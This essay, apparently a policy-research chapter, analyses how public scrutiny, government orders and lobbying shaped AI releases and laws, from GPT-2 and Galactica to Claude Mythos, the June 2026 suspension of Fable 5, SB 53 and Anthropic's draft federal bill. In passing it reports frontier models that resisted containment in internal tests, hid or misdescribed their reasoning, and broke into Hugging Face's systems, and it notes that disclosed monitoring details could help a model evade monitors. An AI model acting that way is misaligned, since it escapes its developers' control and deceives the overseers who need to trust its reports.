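When OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, citing worries about malicious uses such as fake news and automated spam. No law required the delay, and no regulator had asked for it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general precaution, saying that OpenAI did not know what it had built or how text on demand would affect various systems.

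Outside attention came after OpenAI decided to withhold the full model, and much of it was pressure to release it. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger or of making its work impossible to check. In August two recent graduates published their own version of the full model, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI released its full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The criticism and the copied model may have hastened that release, but they can't explain why OpenAI initially withheld the model.

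In November 2022, criticism led Meta to withdraw its public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, after three days. The demo could summarise research and write articles, but scientists quickly posted examples of confident nonsense, including references to papers that did not exist. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained after the withdrawal that people could no longer have fun misusing the demo. No rule had changed, and costs or a competitor are unlikely to have led Meta to withdraw it so quickly.

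However, Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo and left the weights available for researchers to download. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, and kept it online. Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for science, where a false reference does particular damage. A company also gives in to criticism more easily when it has little to lose by withdrawing a product. Meta earned nothing from the demo, while ChatGPT gained a million users in five days.

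### Leaving out the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the European Union because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). Axios reported that Meta's problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act, which was about to enter into force.

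Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. It said it had briefed regulators months in advance and received little feedback, then sent users more than 2 billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June it had to shelve the plan after discussions with regulators. Meta still intended to launch its multimodal model in Britain, whose privacy law is almost identical to the GDPR. Its decision about where to launch therefore depended less on the text of the law than on how it expected regulators to apply it.

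The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions but not the text-only ones. The GDPR covers text as well as photographs, so it does not fully explain why Meta excluded only the multimodal models. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with those models. The exclusion mainly affected European developers, who were well placed to complain to their governments.

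Apple instead blamed a competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors. In June 2024 the company delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU over concerns about the DMA, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced another delay, this time to a rebuilt version of its voice assistant.

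In the second case, Apple's Siri AI would come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset in the EU, but not to iPhones or iPads. The European Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA, but not those of the Mac or the headset. The DMA explains this difference better than the AI Act, privacy law, translation or a shortage of servers, which would have affected all four products.

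Even so, Apple may not have had to withhold the product. In *Apple wants Europe to blink*, Hart reports that the EU says that nothing is stopping a launch. Hart also suggests that Apple wants European customers to blame the EU for the delay. Apple says regulators rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. One proposal was an 18-month rollout plan, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026).

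The two accounts are compatible. Apple could probably launch if it gave rival assistants the access regulators want, but it considers that too great a concession. Withholding the product avoids the concession and puts pressure on the Commission to demand less. Apple's earlier delay ended in spring 2025 without any change to the DMA, which suggests the obstacle was smaller than Apple had implied or that its engineers found a way around it.

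At the end of March 2023, the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Bargaining is a poor explanation for the block, because OpenAI changed its product to get back into the market, as one would expect if the law was a real obstacle.

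### Who decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

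An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior US officials on Mythos's full capabilities before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of AI models about a week before the release.

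Government involvement therefore came before the restricted release. Whether it came before the decision to restrict is less clear, because neither Anthropic nor the officials have said when the company made that decision. There is little sign that officials asked for the limit. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had chosen a small group of partners because of what its tests had found about the model's hacking ability. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* also attributes the decision to worries among the company's leaders. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged bank executives to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems.

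Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was not the reason for the limit either, according to the system card. The policy had stopped covering cyber operations on 24 February, the day Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos.

A shortage of computing capacity is the main rival explanation. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, five times and about four times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run. In late April the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, partly because it feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

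The White House also feared misuse, and unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic tried to more than double its number of customers within a month, which it would probably not have done if safety were an excuse for a shortage of capacity. The hacking results better explain why it restricted access at all, though capacity may have limited how fast it could expand access.

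By May the government was influencing who could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, after several weeks of work with existing partners and the US government. In April the White House had opposed adding about half as many.

### Government orders and requests in June 2026

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

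In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

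Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Scrutiny clearly changed a release, because an official order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. It is less certain that scrutiny led to the promise, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a hostile government could have disrupted the sale.

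The government asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, which supports Anthropic's account of its April decision. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the new model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and on 9 July it released the model to the public.

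| Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit | Company's position | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic | Too capable at hacking for general release | Urged banks to use it, then opposed wider access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Nobody | Commerce Department, by order | The jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall | National security required the suspension |
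| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request | Should not become the long-term default | Such decisions belong to companies |

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited launch to the government's request and to OpenAI's own uncertainty about how people might use the model's new abilities. The request was probably decisive, since OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the process kept its best tools from the people who needed them.

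Officials disagreed publicly about whether companies needed permission to release models. President Trump's 2 June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). The order bars mandatory licensing, and a White House official said no permission was "required or granted" for GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A week earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

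The law did not require OpenAI to comply. But OpenAI announced the limit exactly two weeks after the government shut down the best models of its closest rival, Anthropic, without warning, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The order against Anthropic can't fully explain OpenAI's compliance, because OpenAI had started discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline.

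### Models that stay inside the company

Many disclosure duties begin only when outsiders get access to a model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before its system card appeared. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had not done this with earlier models, and the public learned of the check only from the system card.

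A developer and its critics may also disagree about when a release happens. A post on a discussion site, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date but wrote in that day's announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Rules of this kind give a developer a reason to keep a model in-house. Once it releases the model, it must publish a report, outsiders will look for jailbreaks, and the government may intervene as it did in June. The developer can avoid all this by not releasing the model, and can still use it for research. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. A company that benefits this much from using its own model gives up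 less by not selling it, although it still loses revenue and may lose customers to rivals that release theirs.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies said that staff were considering whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use because of these concerns. Some staff wanted to stop training new models.

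OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills reports that the employees objected to how the models behave, and she does not mention reporting duties among their objections, so scrutiny probably did not cause the debate. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, which suggests that they saw commercial pressure as the main force in favour of release. But if the companies do keep their strongest models to themselves, outsiders will know less about those models, which worry the staff most, than about the released ones.

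Some rules already cover companies' internal use of their models. For example, California requires quarterly risk summaries, which the public cannot read. The European Code of Practice requires model reports to describe how the company has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models, but a model the company never sells may never have one. The Commerce Department's order went furthest, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models.

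Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the European Code specifies which facts about internal deployment companies should disclose. They propose four kinds:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computation it uses.
- **Use:** what tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
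- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how employees report problems.

Their proposal would cover any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Under a narrower definition, a company could exempt an important internal model by selling access to it. They suggest that developers report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If Anthropic had followed that rule, the first scores for Mythos would probably have been due around late February instead of April.

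Disclosure also has risks. A competitor could learn about a new training run months before release, or could shift computing power to internal research after learning that a rival had done so. A detailed description of the monitoring could help a model or an attacker evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted reviewers. They admit that this would not protect a company from a regulator that disliked what it read.

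Arnold and Llerena also want transparency laws to depend less on release. They cite METR and others, who argue that regular reports would reduce the temptation to rush a safety assessment before a launch. Regular reports would also remove one advantage of keeping a model in-house, since the company would have to describe the model whether or not it released it.

### Why some developers publish their weights

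The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline quickly because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have kept using their copies. Greater scrutiny should therefore make large developers more reluctant to publish weights, especially for models that are good at hacking.

Meta's early decisions do not fit that expectation. The weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company started offering them to selected researchers. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the release. Six weeks later, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including for commercial use. Zuckerberg later explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform.

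Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta was spending heavily on researchers and data centres. That investment gave Meta a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself, so his remark is weak evidence that scrutiny had changed the policy.

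OpenAI moved in the opposite direction that summer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's. Eleven days later Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August it released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI probably decided to publish the weights because of Chinese competition. Concern about safety delayed the release by a few weeks, after OpenAI postponed it in July to run more tests.

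Meta and OpenAI faced the same Congress, the same state legislatures and much the same press in 2025. If scrutiny had been the main influence on open release, they should have moved in the same direction. But their commercial positions differed. OpenAI sold stronger models, so it could give one away without undermining its business, while Meta was trying to catch up.

Compute thresholds cannot have discouraged DeepSeek much either. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

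6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the European threshold for systemic-risk models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that Chinese companies publish weights to win users from American rivals with closed models. Developers who build products on a Chinese company's free model may keep using the company's later models and services.

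In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. Masnick reports that their absence drew so much attention that OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic still did not. Signing did not commit either company to publishing the weights of its best models.

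Anthropic has never released a model with open weights, so the attention of 2026 can't be the reason for its policy. It has long warned about the misuse of powerful models, and it earns its revenue by selling access to them. Both are reasons to keep its weights private, and nothing it has done so far shows which matters more to it.

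## How developers influence the rules that apply to them

Developers also help write the rules that apply to them, by lobbying legislators, publishing draft laws and negotiating with officials. The resulting rules often resemble what the companies already do. If a researcher then finds that every company obeys a law, the explanation may be reverse causation, in which legislators copied existing practice into the law.

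Suppose nine of ten large developers publish safety frameworks, and a state then requires all ten to do so. If all ten publish the following year, compliance is 100 per cent, but the law has added at most one framework, unless some of the nine would otherwise have stopped publishing.

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", but that without it, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced the letter in its September analysis of the bill. The draft bill in the committee's July analysis included a finding that developers had already voluntarily committed to safety protocols and to releasing the results of risk assessments.

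Scrutiny may still have mattered earlier, because outsiders can shape a practice before legislators copy it. Supporters of SB 53 told the committee that some required elements of a safety protocol mirrored components of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Companies also fight hardest against the bills that would change the most, and CSIS found that the stricter state bills had failed. This selection effect makes enacted laws a poor guide to what a stricter law would do. The clauses that legislators removed under pressure are better evidence of what developers expected to be burdensome.

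### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, GPT-6 Astra's training would have cost about $1 billion. The maximum penalty for a first offence would then have been about $100 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

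OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate large AI models and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic instead negotiated with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. In July 2024 it asked him to drop a planned regulatory division and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener made both changes in August, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

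Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure and gave the state no power to block a release. In July 2025 the Assembly committee strengthened it by adding yearly audits from 2030 and a duty to report when a model first reached a dangerous level of capability. The final bill included neither requirement. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

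Much of the recorded opposition came from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta.

| Provision | July 2025 draft | Enacted law | Recorded positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Commenters on the governor's expert report had called the audit industry immature |
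| Models covered | All of a large developer's general-purpose models, unless it explained why one posed no material catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations | Coalition: developers should not have to justify leaving a large model out |
| Power to update definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Coalition: the attorney general should not have unchecked authority |
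| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million | Anthropic had suggested $100 million; the coalition opposed any test of company size |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Coalition: the incident definitions were vague and too broad |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | Coalition: detailed disclosures could help attackers |

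The coalition got much of what it wanted on the attorney general's power, the definition of an incident and the amount of detail companies must publish. The higher revenue threshold is harder to attribute to its letters, because the coalition argued that company size was the wrong test and cited DeepSeek as a small company with powerful models. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted medium-sized developers from the heavier duties but did not help OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenues were all far above $500 million. The amendment would therefore have worked against any attempt by the largest companies to use the bill to burden smaller rivals.

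Dropping the audits, by contrast, spared every large developer their expense and intrusion. Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last main round of amendments. In its letter, the company praised the bill for using disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The coalition still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. It called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

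In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law has a narrower provision that lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

These amendments mattered a year later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two most likely reasons California did not treat the break-in as reportable are that the law defines an incident narrowly and covers only models above a certain size. Both limits came from the amendments. The July draft covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models. It would have required the developer to report any loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, and any model that deceived it to get around its controls, whether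 or not that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that draft, the state would have had a much better case for requiring a report from OpenAI. Lobbying therefore probably reduced what a developer had to tell officials, although OpenAI told the public anyway.

### Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold

By 2026 the main debate had moved to Congress. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, eight days after OpenAI issued its own proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A company that wants relief from state laws has less reason to quickly work out the details of what would replace them.

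Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, regularly engage an independent evaluator, and report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The last requirement would restore one of the clauses that California had dropped.

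Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents its proposed requirements for risk reports and evaluators as going further than the laws of California and New York. Neither requirement would change much for Anthropic, because it already published risk reports at least as often as the proposal would require and METR already reviewed its work. Most of its competitors would have to change more.

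David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the lower threshold when Anthropic's draft bill began circulating in Congress. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on 30 November that 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge.

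The general worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape rules to suit themselves. Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If evaluations, reports and an outside reviewer cost $5 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.01 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might gladly pay that amount if the rule also slowed down the smaller one.

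This objection is much weaker under the framework's second test, because a company earning $50 million would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the same $5 million would be about 1 per cent of its revenue. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the bill keeps the second test, few start-ups would face the duties soon. Start-ups that sell systemic-risk models in Europe already face a threshold of 10^25 training operations, with no revenue test.

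Sacks has a stronger case about the longer term. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million at current prices, so the compute test will exclude fewer companies each year, and exclusion will depend mainly on the revenue test. A future Congress could lower or remove that test. Sacks also has an interest, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups.

Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by saying that the lower threshold would cover more of its own models than of its rivals'. This is plausible, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, but outsiders can't check the comparison without compute figures from the other companies. Even if it is true, the added burden on Anthropic may be small, because it already publishes system cards for models below California's threshold and the law would mostly require it to continue. A competitor that publishes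 less would have to do more work for each newly covered model, even if fewer of its models were affected.

The proposal would not cover every rival either. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would fall below even the lower threshold. The proposal would most affect companies with high revenue or research spending, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and little existing safety documentation.

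### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the draft that Anthropic had been circulating, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have a model blocked only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot reports that the department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

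Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would require outside evaluators and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer and users, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

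The draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework in several respects. The framework had suggested licensing evaluators and had accepted preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strongest proposals. It had also listed court enforcement as one of several possible limits on the regulator, but the draft required it.

Hashim connects these choices to the company's treatment by the Trump administration. After the Commerce Department's order in June, the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Its interest in fair procedure is legitimate but also commercial, and the draft protected that interest better than it protected the public from a dangerous model.

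Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it might not have prevented an order like the one in June.

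Cimino defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by pointing out that it came from California law. Companies' existing practices can influence later laws in this way. California based a modest law partly on what companies were already doing, and a company then cited that law as the precedent for a national standard. Mowshowitz answers that the California figures were a compromise and that the Hugging Face break-in has since shown they are too high.

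The backlash over its leaked AI safety bill led Anthropic to say it would rewrite part of the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The same day, Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. Anthropic had circulated the draft privately and announced the revision only after the press had published the draft. Scrutiny can therefore influence the rules developers ask for as well as how they respond to the rules they get.

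Developers can also delay legislation. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The headline does not include what the disagreements were about, so it is not evidence that Anthropic wanted weaker rules.

### The White House accord

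While Congress argued, the administration turned to voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

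Several of the companies had already done much of this. Anthropic had announced its plan to embed outside evaluators by mid-September. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government examine their models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

| Company | In place before the accord | What the accord probably adds |
|---|---|---|
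| Anthropic | Internal risk assessors; reviews by METR; plan for embedded evaluators | A deadline and a formal auditor |
| OpenAI | Safety framework; METR's pilot study; investigation by METR and Redwood Research | A permanent outside auditor |
| Google | Safety framework; METR's pilot study; early government access to models | A permanent outside auditor |
| Meta | Safety framework; METR's pilot study | A permanent outside auditor, at a company that refused the European Code |
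| SpaceX (xAI) | Safety framework; safety chapter of the European Code; early government access to models | A first outside review of its internal controls |
| Nvidia | Safety framework | A first outside review, and perhaps a dedicated safety team |

The commitment to hire auditors is the newest part of the accord for all six, because auditors check whether a company has the controls it claims to have and whether its staff follow them, while evaluators usually test what a model can do. But Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 anyway, so for the large frontier developers that law covers, the accord mainly brings the first audit forward.

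Outside reviews that followed the accord may not have resulted from it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, would probably have happened anyway, because METR had already been reviewing the company's work for a year.

Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so they will choose an auditor before they know what it has to check. TechSpot describes Trump's pact as "morally binding" and largely dependent on companies policing themselves. A company that misses the deadline risks criticism and the administration's displeasure. After the June order against Anthropic, that displeasure may worry developers more than a small fine would.

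### Constraint, record or competitive tool

If a rule constrains developers, they should make burdensome changes when it takes effect and reverse them if it lapses. They should change little at either point if the rule only codifies what they already do. A company that supports a rule to gain an advantage over competitors should already meet most of the rule's requirements, and should oppose versions that would burden it as much as its rivals.

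SB 1047 would have constrained every large developer, which helps to explain the opposition to it. SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and system cards mostly codify what companies already did, though they make it harder to stop. Its ban on false statements and its quarterly summaries of internal risks constrain companies more, because they expose companies to penalties and require them to tell officials things they had not routinely disclosed. The Illinois audits should constrain companies more than either of these provisions, and California's legislators had removed a similar requirement the year before.

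Anthropic's proposals are harder to classify. The lower threshold and regular risk reports would burden it less than most of its competitors, so they could be meant to give it an advantage, but a company that sincerely believed in its own safety practices would propose the same things. The draft's limits on blocking a model are better evidence of its motives, because the government had just used that power against Anthropic, and the company asked for a version that would be hard to use. Its promised revision will also be informative if it makes blocking easier as well as narrowing preemption.

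Better evidence would come from companies' compliance budgets before and after each rule, and from the dated drafts and letters they send to legislators. If Anthropic's costs under its own bill were as high as its rivals', the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker. Compute totals for every company's models would show whether the lower threshold covers more of Anthropic's models.

The accord will provide some evidence sooner. Nvidia and SpaceX have the least experience of outside review, so a thorough audit at either company early in 2027 would suggest that the promise had had an effect. At Anthropic, a more informative sign would be whether the new auditor gets more or less access than METR already had.
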